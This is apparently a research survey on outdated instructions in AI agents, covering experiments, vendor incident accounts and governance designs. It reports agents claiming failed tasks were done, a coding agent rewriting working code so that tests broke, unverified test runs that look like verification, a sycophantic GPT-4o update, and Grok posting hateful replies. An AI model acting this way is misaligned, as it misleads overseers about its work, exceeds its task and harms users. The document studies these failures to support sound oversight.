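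Real errors in path claims were more evenly divided. About 56% were present from the start, including paths with the wrong capitalization and folders that a team had planned but never built. The other 44% were claims that had gone stale.

### Published and leaked system prompts

System prompts are harder to study because few companies publish their version histories. For *Configuration, Not Conscience* (2026), Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis collected 407 prompts from 62 companies. Nearly all came from leaks or reconstructions, but 31 were official versions that Anthropic had published with dates.

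In Anthropic's official series of prompts, the total of words added and removed averaged 1,319 per release for Sonnet models and 1,424 for Opus models. A replaced word counts twice, so replacing about 700 words could account for these totals. That is nearly a quarter of the average length of five recent official prompts, which was 3,080 words. Each release brought a new model or a new version of the prompt, so the figures don't show how often Anthropic corrected a stale line.

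A leaked series of Claude prompts seems to show more than ten times as much change, with an average of 15,049 words per step. Much of this probably comes from how people obtained the prompts. Patsakis and colleagues compared five official prompts with leaked copies for the same models and found that the leaked copies were five to eight times longer, mainly because they included instructions for tools. If one leak captures the tool instructions and the next does not, thousands of words seem to disappear even though the company may have changed nothing. The official series, by contrast, leaves out the tool instructions and so misses any changes to them. None of the four collections had a comparable dated series from another company.

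The prompts also contained many details that can expire, such as dates, web addresses, version numbers and model names. A leaked prompt for Anthropic's Cowork agent had 922 such details in 34,900 words. Of these, 753 were mentions of 15 model identifiers, about 50 each, so renaming one model could require dozens of edits. If each name were stored once and inserted by software wherever it appears in the prompt, renaming a model would take one edit.

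### Coding files as a stand-in for other instructions

All the detailed histories come from coding, though stale instructions probably matter more to the public in other areas. Customer-service prompts and company policies are usually private, and Chakrabarti states that his results do not extend to system prompts. The nearest evidence he cites is a study by Tafreshipour and colleagues of prompts in software repositories, where additions were also the most common kind of edit.

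Coding instruction files are likely to be easier to keep current than customer-service prompts. A program can check whether a folder exists, but it can't easily tell whether a paraphrase of the refund policy is still accurate. A developer can also move a folder and correct the instruction in one commit, while a finance manager who changes the refund terms may not know that a prompt mentions them. Outdated claims in customer-service prompts may therefore be corrected less often than the 61% rate for path claims. But many company policies change less often than the layout of a young software project, so instructions based on them may go stale more slowly.

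The study by Denisov-Blanch and colleagues shows that companies will sometimes give researchers access to private files if the results don't identify the companies. A company can also check its own prompts by drawing 100 factual claims from them at random and asking the owner of the policy behind each claim whether it is still true. If five were wrong, the 95% interval for the error rate would run from about 2% to 11%, which is precise enough to decide whether the prompts need a full review.

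## What agents do when their instructions are out of date

Repository studies can show that a stale line stayed in an instruction file for weeks, but not whether any agent obeyed it. To test this, researchers have run agents on the same task several times, changing only the instruction. Most of these experiments use coding agents, but several cover bookings, business decisions and customer support.

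### When the instruction file and the code disagree

Suppose a team wrote in its instruction file that the project reports progress with Python's `print` function. The team later moved the whole project to `logging`, a more structured way to record messages, but nobody updated the file. An agent adding a feature has to choose between `print` and `logging`.

Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, built 40 small Python projects, each with three to eight working modules, passing tests, a stale instruction file and a request for a new feature. Building the feature required four or five choices between two conventions, such as two ways to store amounts of money. The existing code always used one convention and the instruction file called for the other. Across the projects, each convention appeared sometimes in the code and sometimes in the file, so a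 model's own preference for one, such as `logging`, couldn't explain the overall result. Claude Code (running Claude Sonnet 5.5) and Codex CLI (running GPT-6 Sol) each built every feature twice with the stale file alone and twice with one extra sentence of guidance, for a total of 320 runs.

With the stale file alone, 649 of 720 choices (90.1%) matched the file, 4.2% matched the code, and the rest matched neither. Codex CLI followed the file somewhat more often (93.9%) than Claude Code (86.4%). The main exceptions were choices about money and configuration, where Claude Code followed the file less than half the time.

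The two agents differed more in what they told the user. Claude Code pointed out the conflict in its final reply in 79 of 80 runs, yet 86.2% of its choices in those runs still followed the file. In one reply it listed practices in the existing code, including `logging`, that "go against CLAUDE.md", as if the code were at fault. Codex CLI pointed out the conflict in only 2 of 80 replies. In 60 runs it followed the file without comment. In the other 20 it rewrote existing code to match the file, removing a median of 198 lines from nine files, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of those 20 runs.

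An earlier experiment, reported in *The Working Set of a Coding Agent* (Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues, 2026), found even stricter obedience. The researchers put a written coding standard into a project whose code did the opposite on four or ten points. In all 39 trials, the agents followed the standard on every contested point. Because agents might follow a good standard just by writing sensible code, the researchers also ran trials in which the standard required the worse practice and the code showed the better one. For example, the standard required storing money as floating-point numbers, which can introduce rounding errors. The agents still followed the standard.

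Mohammadi and colleagues then scored 3,385 decisions by whether the agent chose the better practice. The agent always did when given a correct standard and never did when given a wrong one. With no standard, it picked up the better practice from the code in only 33% of decisions, so working code is a weak guide even when nothing contradicts it.

Both experiments used artificial projects, and nobody watched the runs in Xu and Wu's experiment. A developer who read Claude Code's warning could have told it to use `logging`, but no developer is reading the warnings when a fleet of agents works overnight.

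### Why agents follow the file

Xu and Wu attribute the result to how the instructions and the code reach the model. The agent's software places the instruction file in a message to the model, and Claude Code introduces it with an order to follow the contents exactly as written. The model sees the existing code only as tool output, when the agent opens a file. Developers train models to rank instructions above tool output so that a web page with hidden commands can't take over an agent. This training also leads models to rank an outdated instruction above the code it once described.

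If this is right, agents should follow the file even after they notice the conflict, and an instruction that ranks the code above the file should make them follow the code instead. Claude Code's replies confirmed the first prediction. Xu and Wu tested the second by adding a sentence to the user's own instruction file, which applies to all of that user's projects. In it, they told agents to "follow the conventions used in the existing code" when documentation and code disagree, and to point out each inconsistency in the final reply. The share of choices that matched the code rose from 4.2% to 91.4%. No agent rewrote existing code, and tests passed in all 160 runs, up from 89.4%.

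The second test is weaker than it looks, because nearly any theory predicts that agents will follow the code more often when told to. Agents might also prefer a written rule because it is easier to apply than a pattern they have to infer from several modules. A better test would deliver the same rule as tool output. Mohammadi and colleagues came close, since their standard was a file in the project and the tasks apparently told the agent to reread it. The agents obeyed it every time. That fits Xu and Wu's explanation only if an instruction to consult a document gives the document authority, as OpenAI's Model Spec allows. Mohammadi and colleagues did not settle the cause.

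### Missing folders and tests that never ran

An agent can follow an outdated convention without causing an error, but it usually causes one if it tries to use a folder that no longer exists. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with three stale lines from active open-source projects. Each line named a path that had been correct until someone moved the files. The researchers had Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 do 22 bug-fixing tasks in these projects, each with the line left stale, corrected or deleted. The table shows how many of the 732 runs used the old path.

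| What the stale line gave | Left stale | Corrected | Deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| A command for running tests | 78 of 80 | 0 of 80 | 1 of 80 |
| A procedure for adding a component | 55 of 80 | 0 of 80 | 20 of 80 |
| The location of a file | 0 of 84 | 0 of 84 | 0 of 84 |

The rows differ largely because of the tasks. Every fix in the first project ended with running the tests, so agents nearly always needed the command. No task in the last project needed the file named in the stale line. In the middle project, agents went to the old folder in 39 of 40 runs when the bug report was vague, but in only 16 of 40 when it named the faulty function.

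Agents fixed the bug in nearly every run, whichever version of the line they had. But in 19 of Sonnet's 40 runs with the stale test command, the first check of the fix ran no tests. The folder named in the command was gone, so the test program found no tests and exited with an error. The agents had passed its output through a second program that shows only the first or last few lines, and the shell reported that program's success instead of the error. Anyone counting test commands in the log would have recorded the fix as verified in these runs.

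Sonnet made 7.8 tool calls per task with the stale command and 5.8 with the corrected one. This comparison was exploratory, and Haiku's runs varied too much to show any difference. At that rate, a fleet that did 1,000 such tasks a week would make about 2,000 extra calls a week until somebody edited one line.

Of the 133 runs that used an old path, 130 still found the right place, usually by searching the project. Only 21 of them mentioned the outdated line in the final reply, and none suggested correcting it. No run in the experiment edited an instruction file. The prompt contained only a bug report, so agents might correct the file if someone asked them to.

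Mehtiyev and colleagues propose safeguards they did not test. The software that loads an instruction file could flag paths that don't exist, much as Ghimire and Damian's program did for thousands of claims. Agents could also treat "no tests ran" as a failure.

### Tools that change without an error

A missing folder gives an agent a reason to search for the right one, but many online services give no sign that a request is out of date. *Experience Rot* (Xu, Yin et al., 2026) tested six models with a calendar, a task list and a mail program whose interfaces changed between tasks. The calendar, for example, renamed its participants field from "attendees" to "guests". It still accepted requests that used the old name, but stored the event without any participants.

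In this study, the stale instruction was the agent's own earlier success, which stayed in its conversation as an example to copy. In one set of tests, the documentation gave a value's range but not its meaning, such as whether priority 1 is the highest or the lowest. Agents succeeded 63% of the time when they had no earlier task to draw on, 100% when their experience was up to date, and 23% when it was outdated.

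Agents with outdated experience often failed even when the documentation was complete. Depending on the change, they succeeded in 26% to 49% of tasks, while inexperienced agents succeeded in 88% to 100%. The 49% came from tests where the agent could already see the tool's current definition, including the new field or value. In 347 of 348 failed runs with complete documentation, the agent told the user that the task was done.

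Experienced agents seem to have relied on their experience instead of checking the documentation. When only the documentation gave the field names, every inexperienced agent searched it before making a change, but at most 6% of experienced agents did, whether or not their experience was still valid. The failure also appeared when the experience was in memory files, retrieved notes or saved skills, and it grew with the number of earlier tasks.

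Announcing the update barely helped. An instruction to read the documentation worked only if it was next to the request and the documentation contained the answer. Reading back the stored result worked, but took more than twice as many model calls. The extra calls are reasonable for a payment or a booking, but perhaps excessive for a draft that a person will read anyway.

### Old notes and changing company policies

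Agents can also inherit stale notes from earlier work. Nakayashiki (2026), in *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked*, gave models six one-line notes about a business with declining results. One note stated that a targeted discount had hurt customer retention and that the company should not use it again. A later record had withdrawn this prohibition. The agent could look up the sources of two notes before deciding what to do. Looking up the discount note would have revealed the later record.

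The models could check two of the six notes. They checked the outdated one in about a fifth of runs, less often than the third expected from picking at random, and 77% of their decisions in the main experiment followed it. When Nakayashiki used one of the two lookups to check that note for them, decisions that agreed with the current record rose from 34 to 145 out of 150.

Agents seem to treat a firm prohibition as settled. When Nakayashiki removed the prohibition and the bad result from the note, agents checked its source in 67% of runs. Adding the date of the latest source record to each note did not clearly change which notes agents checked, but a one-sentence rule telling them to prefer checking notes that limit an action they are considering did. In a later experiment, the rule raised the share of correct decisions by 89 percentage points. It depends on each note having a link to its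 current source, which memory entries in many systems lack.

Company policies are harder to test because they are spread over many documents. In *Context2Agent Bench*, Devanathan, E and colleagues (2026) had coding agents build customer-support agents from the records of fictional companies and update those agents as the companies' policies changed over six stages. Simulated customers then brought the support agents 668 different tickets in 15,571 conversations. One company was an airline with more than 10,000 documents, including old drafts and superseded rules.

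The airline's support agents that searched the original documents did 11 to 13 percentage points worse on tickets where a rule had changed than on tickets where the rule was new. The gap was 3 to 7 points for agents that worked from notes, prompts or graphs, which the builder had compiled from the documents and rewrote at each stage. This is probably because rewriting a note replaces the old rule, while agents searching the original documents can still find both versions.

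A few outdated versions did little damage, but with six or more, the agent's success rate fell from about seven in ten to one in three on tickets where it had every rule it needed. Tickets about frequently changed rules may also be harder for other reasons, and each combination of builder and design ran only once.

Updating the support agents also went wrong in ways familiar from document control. Claude Sonnet 5.5, working as a builder, selected documents by modification date and missed newly added files, and its support agent's performance dropped sharply. A master list of current documents would have made the omission easy to spot. Two other builders ran regression tests that left out a new limit on prompt length, and their agents then failed because the prompts were too long.

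The answers in a regression test can be wrong too. *PolicyBank* (2026) builds on audits of τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents. The audits found that some official answers contradicted the policy documents the agents received, so an agent that followed the written policy would have failed those tasks. A company that changes its refund terms therefore has to update its test answers along with its prompts.

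### Contradictory instructions and long sessions

If someone adds a new rule without removing the stale one it replaces, the model receives both as instructions. *ConInstruct* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested models on requests that contained contradictions, such as asking for an email with exactly five sentences and at least ten. When a request contained one or two conflicts, GPT-4o answered without mentioning them in 97.5% of cases, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 alerted the user in 45%. Both models were good at finding contradictions when asked to look for them.

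*Silent Arbitration* (Lee, Kum and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap in five small and mid-sized models given two opposing personas of equal rank. The models raised the conflict in 96% of responses when asked whether the personas were compatible, but half of their answers to ordinary tasks never mentioned it. These experiments tested older or smaller models on conflicts of style or character, so the rates may not hold for company policies in current agents. They do suggest that asking a model directly whether a prompt contradicts itself is an easy check to run before the prompt goes live.

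Adding a conflicting rule in another file may not cancel the old one. In *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, McMillan (2026) told Claude Code to begin every function it wrote or changed with the comment `// @tracked`. In some runs, a second file prohibited such comments. About 64% of functions had the comment, with or without the second file. The original rule was worded more forcefully and specifically, which may have helped it prevail.

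McMillan's full experiment covered 1,650 sessions and 16,050 functions, mostly with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Compliance did not detectably depend on the length of the file (25 to 500 lines), the position of the rule or the number of files. Shortening a file of this size still saves a human reviewer time, but these results give no reason to expect the agent to comply better.

Compliance declined as a session went on. Each additional function lowered the odds of compliance by about 5.6% on average. If the odds start at 3 to 1 (75%), ten functions later they are 3 × 0.944¹⁰, or about 1.7 to 1 (63%). McMillan noticed this pattern only during the analysis, and it varied between tasks, with no steady decline in one of them. If logs show that an agent stopped following a rule late in a session, the agent may have drifted even though the instruction was still good.

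### Correcting or deleting a stale line

Deleting a stale line is quicker than correcting it because nobody has to find out what the line should say. In Mehtiyev and colleagues' experiment, deletion prevented most visits to the old paths, but agents still guessed the old folder in 20 of 80 runs of the procedure project. When the stale test command was deleted, Sonnet had to find the right one itself and averaged 7.8 tool calls, the same as with the stale line. Correcting the line reduced the average to 5.8.

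Mohammadi and colleagues recommend deleting an out-of-date convention file rather than leaving it in place. Their figures support this, though a correct file worked better still. Agents made the better choice 0% of the time with an out-of-date file, 33% with no file and 100% with a correct one.

Deleting a clause is riskier when the agent can't find the answer elsewhere. Devanathan and colleagues removed the clause that named the team responsible for exporting audit logs. The support agents should have left the field alone or passed the request to a person. Instead, agents from six of the seven builders sent every ticket about these exports to a team named only in a retired note clearly marked as no longer applicable. To prevent this, the company would have had to remove the retired note as well.

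Operators also cannot rely on agents to stop when information is missing. Mohammadi and colleagues deleted every value that a set of edits depended on. In all eight trials, Claude Opus reported that it was blocked, while GPT-5 in Codex CLI never did and continued with wrong values.

Maintainers should correct a stale line that agents still need. If nobody yet knows the right answer, they can replace the line with an instruction to ask a named person. They can delete lines that no task needs any more, such as advice written for a model the company has stopped using.

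### The precedence sentence as a remedy

Xu and Wu's sentence takes almost no effort to add, and it works even before anyone has found the outdated line. Their experiment shows that agents obey it. But in all 40 of their projects, the file was outdated and the code was right, so they did not test what happens when the file is right and the code is wrong.

A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose the file is outdated in a share q of disagreements, and agents respond in the same way whether it is outdated or correct. When the file is outdated, the sentence raises the share of correct choices by 87.2 points, from 4.2% to 91.4%. When the file is correct, the sentence lowers that share from 90.1% to at most 8.6%, a loss of at least 81.5 points. With the smallest possible loss, the sentence helps overall if

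87.2q > 81.5(1 − q)

which means q must be above 48%. With the largest possible loss, the threshold is 51%. If all mistakes are equally costly, the sentence is therefore worth adding only where the file is to blame for about half of the disagreements or more.

That share depends on the kind of line. When a file names a folder that has moved, the file is always wrong. But most of the broken design rules that Ghimire and Damian found had never matched the code, and some of them described a goal, such as phasing out a design library. An agent given Xu and Wu's sentence might have followed the existing code and used that library again.

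Xu and Wu distinguish descriptions from rules. "We use print for progress messages" is a description, which an agent can check against the code. "Run the tests before you commit" is a rule, and it stays valid however often people ignore it. At Texas City, an instruction to follow existing practice over the written procedure would have meant overfilling the tower.

The wording of a line often doesn't show whether it records an old habit or announces a new policy. "Use print() for progress messages" could be either. Only the author knows, so the author should say which it is when writing the line. The table lists what an agent could then do about a disagreement.

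| Instruction | What the agent finds | What it should do |
|---|---|---|
| The project uses `print` for messages | All existing code uses `logging` | Follow the code and report the line |
| Run the tests before every commit | Earlier commits skipped the tests | Follow the rule |
| Run the tests in a named folder | The folder has moved | Run them in the new folder and report the line |
| Do not use the old design library | Existing code still uses it | Follow the rule in new code |
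| Customers have 30 days to claim a refund | The current company policy gives 14 days | Follow the current policy and report the line |

For agents outside coding, a precedence sentence would need to name the source that prevails. A company could tell its support agents that the current refund policy overrides any copy in a prompt or memory note. The sentence should cover only particular facts from sources the company controls. A general instruction to trust whatever the agent retrieves would undo the protection against hidden commands, because anyone who could edit a retrieved page could then redirect the agent.

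The request to report inconsistencies is safer than the rule about precedence because it doesn't depend on which source is right. With the full sentence, Codex CLI reported the conflict in all 80 runs, compared with 2 of 80 without it. Xu and Wu did not test the request alone, so it is uncertain whether the request would also stop the rewrites. Someone with the authority to correct the file must also read the reports. Claude Code reported the conflict in nearly every run even without the sentence, but the next run still started from the same stale line.

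## Incidents caused by changes to deployed AI systems

A company whose product starts to malfunction has to find the cause, often while customers are complaining, whereas researchers who test agents on an outdated line know in advance which line is wrong. xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic have published accounts of eight changes in 2025 and 2026 that made their products worse. Three changed the text a model received, which a company can undo by restoring the earlier wording. Three changed settings or software around the model, and two replaced the model itself.

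### Two prompt failures at xAI

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone changed the prompt of the Grok bot that answers posts on the social network X. According to xAI's statement, which VentureBeat reproduced, the change directed Grok to give a particular response on a political topic. Grok began raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, including one about a baseball player's salary. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reports that this stopped within a few hours and that someone deleted many of the replies. xAI ignored reporters' questions for more than a day before explaining the cause late on 15 May.

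xAI already had a review process for prompt changes, but whoever made the edit had got around it. The company promised further checks so that employees could not change the prompt without review, a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock, and publication of its prompts on GitHub. It did not name the person responsible or release the wording of the edit. Grok told one user that a "rogue employee" had done it, but a chatbot's reply is poor evidence about its maker's staff. xAI had also blamed an unauthorised prompt change for an incident in February, as The Decoder (2025) notes, so this was the second such explanation in about three months.

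The next failure came less than two months later, at about 11 p.m. on 7 July, when xAI updated code upstream of the bot and unexpectedly brought deprecated instructions back into use. Grok posted antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's account at length. Staff noticed the bad replies on the morning of 8 July, but the company disabled the bot only after the update had been live for 16 hours. That would have been about 3 p.m., at least three hours after staff noticed the replies.

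xAI looked for the cause by running ablations, tests that remove parts of a prompt to see whether the behaviour changes. It blamed three of the old lines: that Grok was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", that it should reflect the tone and context of a post, and that it should reply like a human and keep things engaging. xAI concluded that these lines had led Grok to put engagement ahead of its core values and to echo hateful posts earlier in a thread. It removed the old code and restructured the system.

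Like Knight Capital, xAI had stopped using something without deleting it, and a later update revived it. The review that xAI promised in May might not have caught this, because an engineer who changes code may not think of the change as a prompt edit. To catch it, a reviewer would have needed to compare the whole text that reached the model before and after the update. The round-the-clock monitoring doesn't seem to have helped much. Either the worst replies began hours after the update, or nobody caught them overnight.

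xAI's explanation is also incomplete. Over the preceding holiday weekend, as PolitiFact recounts, it had added the line about "politically incorrect" claims to Grok's public prompt. xAI soon deleted that line but did not list it among the three culprits. The new line and the old ones encouraged similar behaviour and took effect within days of each other. The old lines may have been enough by themselves, or they may have done this much damage only in combination with the new one. xAI named the lines it blamed without publishing results that would settle this.

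### Three overlapping changes to Claude Code

Anthropic began investigating complaints about Claude Code in early March 2026 and eventually traced them to three separate changes, which it describes in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*.

On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model thinks before it responds, from high to medium. At the high setting, Claude sometimes thought for so long that the program appeared to have frozen. Anthropic's tests had predicted the effect of the change fairly well, showing slightly worse results at medium effort but much shorter waits. However, the company misjudged which of the two its users cared about more. When users complained, it first added notices reminding them that they could change the setting, but most kept the default. Anthropic restored the high default on 7 April.

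The second change, on 26 March, was meant to save money and time when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. The software was supposed to discard Claude's older reasoning once, but a bug made it do so again at every later turn, leaving Claude with less and less of the reasoning behind its edits. The change had passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of tests, and use by staff. Two unrelated experiments made the bug hard to reproduce inside the company. Anthropic needed more than a week to confirm the cause and released a fix on 10 April.

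The third change was an edit to the system prompt. Anthropic's new model, Opus 4.7, tended to be wordy, so on 16 April the company added a line limiting text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100, unless the task needed more. It also gave the line to two other models that did not need it. Several weeks of tests had shown no harm. During the investigation, Anthropic removed lines from the prompt one by one and ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.7 and the older Opus 4.6. Anthropic withdrew the line on 20 April.

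A drop of this size is easy to miss. Suppose an agent passes 80% of test tasks with the old prompt and 77% with the new one, and each version attempts a separate set of n tasks. The standard error of the difference is

√((0.80 × 0.20 + 0.77 × 0.23) / n)

With 100 tasks each, this is 5.8 percentage points, nearly twice the drop itself. For an 80% chance of detecting the drop at the usual 5% significance level, each version would need

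n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.337 / 0.03²

or about 2,900 tasks. Running both versions on the same tasks would reduce the number, but a team that tries a new prompt on a few dozen examples can rule out only large failures.

The three faults affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a general and erratic decline. If each complaint had included the exact version of the software, prompt and settings in use, Anthropic could have sorted the complaints by version and checked whether they increased after each change.

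Anthropic now plans to run a broad set of tests on every model for each change to Claude Code's system prompt. It has also built tools that make these changes easier to review and audit. Any change that might make the agent less capable will get a longer trial and a gradual release. The company also added guidance to its own CLAUDE.md file to keep lines meant for one model from reaching others. This is a weak control, because Anthropic tells customers that CLAUDE.md files do not enforce anything. A program that rejects any model-specific line that doesn't name its model would be more reliable.

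Anthropic's withdrawal of the length limits may not have removed them everywhere. InfoQ (2026) reports that a Reddit user still found them in the system prompt after the company's announcement. The correction came with a particular release, so the user may have been running an older version, but that would still leave an agent working under a withdrawn instruction.

### A setting that OpenAI lowered by mistake

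ChatGPT users can choose how long a reasoning model thinks. On 10 January 2026, OpenAI shortened the Standard and Light settings because users seemed to prefer faster answers. The same update unintentionally shortened the Extended setting for GPT-5.2, which people choose when they want the model to think longer. OpenAI restored the Extended setting on 4 February, 25 days later. In its short notice, OpenAI did not explain how the mistake happened or who noticed it, and did not announce any new control.

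During those weeks, the Extended label no longer described what its users were getting. As with the lead-test alert in Boston, staff would not have found the error by testing only what they meant to change. A simple program could have revealed it by listing every setting the update changed, so that someone could account for each one.

### Faults that came from training

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

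OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains more fully how the update came about. OpenAI's reinforcement learning combines several reward signals. The company had added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers, and had made changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

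Before release, OpenAI ran automated tests, had experts talk to the model and gave it to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some of the experts felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the required tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI judged that the favourable results outweighed the experts' unease, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy, so reviewing the document more often would not have caught the problem. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the company had deployed a model whose goals clearly differed from the ones the company wanted. The missing control was a test of whether the new model followed the Model Spec's section on sycophancy.

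By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous model, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to avoid causing new problems. The rollback also removed any improvements the update had made.

A hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted GPT-4o's system prompt before and after the rollback, and to have identified changes that could have caused the flattery. If the earlier copy dated from before Sunday night, some of the differences he found may have been part of OpenAI's emergency fix rather than the cause of the flattery.

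OpenAI now treats behaviour problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as grounds for blocking a release, even if the evidence is hard to quantify. It added sycophancy to its release tests and promised to announce small updates along with their known limitations. It hadn't announced this update in advance because it expected the effects to be subtle.

Five weeks later, OpenAI caught another fault sooner. Automated monitoring detected a rise in flagged content after the company deployed a new version of its o4-mini model, intended to improve the length of answers. On 6 June 2025, less than a week after the release, OpenAI announced it was going back to the earlier version.

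A trained habit can also persist after the instruction it came with is removed. ChatGPT used to have an optional "Nerdy" personality, and some of the training associated with it rewarded mentions of goblins. OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed that reward and filtered the training data. But as OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* explains, the company had begun training GPT-5.5 before it found the cause. GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did. Employees noticed this while testing the model in Codex, and the company added a line to the prompt to curb the habit. That line needs a note saying why it was added and for which model, so that someone can delete it once a later model no longer has the habit.

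### How long the faults lasted

The table gives both times from the start of each release.

| Change | Who could make it | Testing beforehand | Time to detection | Time to reversal | Control added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok, May 2025: prompt edit | Someone able to bypass review | Not disclosed | A few hours at most | A few hours | Stricter review, published prompts, constant monitoring |
| Grok, July 2025: old instructions revived | Staff who update upstream code | Not disclosed | By the next morning | 16 hours, by disabling the bot | Old code removed, system restructured |
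| Claude Code, April 2026: length limits in prompt | Anthropic, as a planned change | Several weeks of internal tests | Within 4 days | 4 days | Broad tests on each model for every prompt change |
| Claude Code, March 2026: lower default effort | Anthropic, as a planned change | Tests of quality and delay | Complaints soon after release | 34 days | Longer trials and gradual release |
| Claude Code, March 2026: lost reasoning | Anthropic, through a bug | Code reviews, automated tests, staff use | Over a week to confirm the cause | 15 days | Wider code review, more staff on the public version |
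| ChatGPT, January 2026: Extended thinking lowered | OpenAI, by mistake in a planned change | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | 25 days | None announced |
| GPT-4o, April 2025: new training | OpenAI, after a release review | Automated tests, experts, trial with users | 3 days | Prompt edit after 3 days, old model back after about 5 | Behaviour can block a release; sycophancy tests |
| o4-mini, June 2025: new model version | OpenAI | Not disclosed | Under a week | Rollback announced within a week | None announced |

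The prompt faults ended soonest, but only partly because they were easy to reverse. How easily people could notice a fault also mattered. Anyone reading X could see that Grok was praising Hitler, whereas a user whose model thinks for less time than before sees only an answer that may be worse. OpenAI's lowered setting lasted 25 days, although it was probably among the easiest of the eight faults to correct, since OpenAI only had to restore the old value.

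Some of the delay came from deciding what to do once the fault was known. Anthropic heard complaints about the lower effort setting soon after releasing it, then spent several weeks trying to make the setting clearer. A company could shorten this stage by deciding before a release what would make it reverse the change. For example, it could automatically restore the old prompt if complaints double within a week, then investigate.

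In all four cases where the company described its tests, the change passed or looked like an acceptable trade-off. Repeating the same tests more carefully would have helped little. The tests that eventually exposed the problem with Anthropic's length limits covered more kinds of work, and the experts who doubted GPT-4o had noticed something that no test measured. The new controls mostly address the failure that prompted them, which is sensible but doesn't prevent other kinds of failure, as xAI found in July.

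### Faults that stay out of public view

These eight accounts can't show how often changes to AI systems go wrong. None of the companies publishes how many prompt edits it makes in a year, and each decides which failures to explain and in how much detail. Anthropic and OpenAI wrote long accounts of problems that users were already discussing publicly, while the explanation of the lowered thinking setting was a few sentences long.

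Outsiders can sometimes see that a system's behaviour has changed without being able to tell why. On 29 September 2026 the US government launched America.gov, a chatbot that uses official sources to answer questions. Legum (2026) reports in *Watch Trump's new chatbot debunk his lies* that the chatbot contradicted a claim by President Trump about grocery prices in the morning, refused to answer the question in the afternoon, and was answering such questions again by evening. According to The Straits Times' *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026), the next day it declined a question about fraud in the 2020 election that it had answered at launch, but still contradicted Trump on inflation.

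Legum considers this censorship by the administration. The White House said only that the site would continue to be updated, and The Straits Times found it unclear whether anyone had altered the settings. Someone may have edited the prompt or added a filter, but a language model can also give different answers to the same question. Asking the question 20 times on each day could have largely ruled out chance, but finding out who changed what would still require a dated record of the chatbot's instructions.

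Incidents caused by outdated company policies are even harder to find in public reports. The nearest well-known case is Moffatt, which concerned what Air Canada's chatbot told a customer. *An SA perspective on AI chatbots and corporate liability* (Durman, Manavhela and Maphupha, 2026) discusses it as a test of whether a company is responsible for its chatbot's misleading statements. But a chatbot can give a misleading answer even when the policy is current. *Courts to Companies* (PYMNTS, 2026) describes chatbots that fill gaps with invented answers that sound like policy, and courts, regulators and insurers that make businesses bear the cost.

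A customer can't tell an invented refund rule from an outdated one, and neither looks like a malfunction. Suppose an AI support agent tells 200 people that they have 30 days to return a purchase, when the company has cut the period to 14. Those who return it within 14 days never find out about the error. Those who are refused may complain to the company, but few of these complaints will be reported in the news. In automated work, there may be no customer to complain. InfoQ quotes a Claude Code user who warned that drops in quality are obvious in a conversation but go unnoticed in an automated pipeline "until 3 tasks downstream".

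The company is better placed to tell the two faults apart. If it keeps its old policies, it can compare each disputed answer with them. An answer that matches last year's terms probably came from a stale copy, so staff should search the prompts, memory and retrieved files for it. If an answer matches no version, the model more likely made it up, and correcting documents may not prevent another such error.

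## A control system for a fleet of agents, worked through

A company can match a disputed answer to an old policy only if it has kept its old policies and knows which version each agent was using. Several recent designs would keep these records, though their designers have tested them mostly on small or simulated systems. An invented retailer with 200 agents shows how the designs might work together. On 1 March 2027, the retailer will cut its return period from 30 days to 14.

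### Published designs and their tests

*Agentic Configuration Management (ACM)* (Quessada-Vial, 2026) describes the most complete design, which adapts the methods software engineers use to track versions. Every prompt, tool, model and policy becomes a numbered item that nobody can edit in place, so each change creates a new revision. The software then follows the links between items to find what else the change affects. Quessada-Vial ran 27 scripted scenarios on each of three agent frameworks, and the software gave the expected result every time. This shows that the software works as designed, but it is weak evidence that the design prevents mistakes, because the rules, the software and the scenarios all come from the same study.

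In *Recursive Governance*, Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026) propose a stricter system for financial institutions. An agent may run only while a central inventory lists it as validated, and if one agent fails its tests, the system blocks every agent that depends on it. In a simulation of 17 agents, one failure blocked exactly the six agents that depended on the failed one, a result the blocking rule guarantees. The simulation used synthetic data and no language model.

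*Prompts for Public-Sector LLMs Should Be Governed as Commons* (Mushkani, 2026) describes Prompt Commons, a shared store of versioned prompts designed for public bodies. Community groups can propose prompts and, in the system's strictest version, block a harmful one until a review with a deadline resolves the dispute. In a pilot, one model chose between priorities in 50 short street-planning dilemmas. It chose a compromise in 24% with a single author's prompt and in 48% to 52% with prompts from the store. The pilot shows that the choice of prompt affects the model's choices, but it does not show that version control prevents errors.

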